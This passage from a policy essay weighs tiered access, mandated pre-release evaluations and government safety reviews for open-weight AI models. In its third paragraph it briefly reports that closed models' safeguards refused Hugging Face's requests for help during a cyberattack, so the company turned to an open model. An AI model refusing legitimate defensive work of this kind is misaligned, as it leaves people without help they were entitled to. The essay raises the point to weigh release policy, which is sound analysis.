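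Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) set out the second of these in *Beyond the Binary*. They call size an imperfect proxy but still use it to show that "open-weight" is too broad a category, since some of the ten most downloaded text generators were about 400 times larger than others. They would base their tiers on risk assessments instead. Their later article suggests that developers might eventually give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. This would add a stage between hosted fine-tuning and public weights, but one leak would end that stage, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

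Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* responds to the worry that American companies publish too few open models. It proposes letting companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they commit to regular open releases. Each model would have to pass an independent evaluation before release. This would give outsiders more influence than they had over gpt-oss or Inkling, but a promised schedule would also create pressure to pass models on time. The evaluation would protect the public only if a failed test could delay a release indefinitely.

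Critics of stricter rules point to the drawbacks of keeping models closed. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to one of Z.ai's open GLM models during a cyberattack after closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Anyone deciding releases by tests therefore has to weigh the benefits of a release as well as the harm it might add. Early access for defenders would have met Hugging Face's need without public weights, but only if the company had been approved for it before the attack.

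Governments have not settled whether their own tests should cover open models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently left out open models, including Chinese ones and those of American companies such as Meta. If so, the government is reviewing only models that their developers can still restrict or withdraw after release, and not open models, which nobody can recall.
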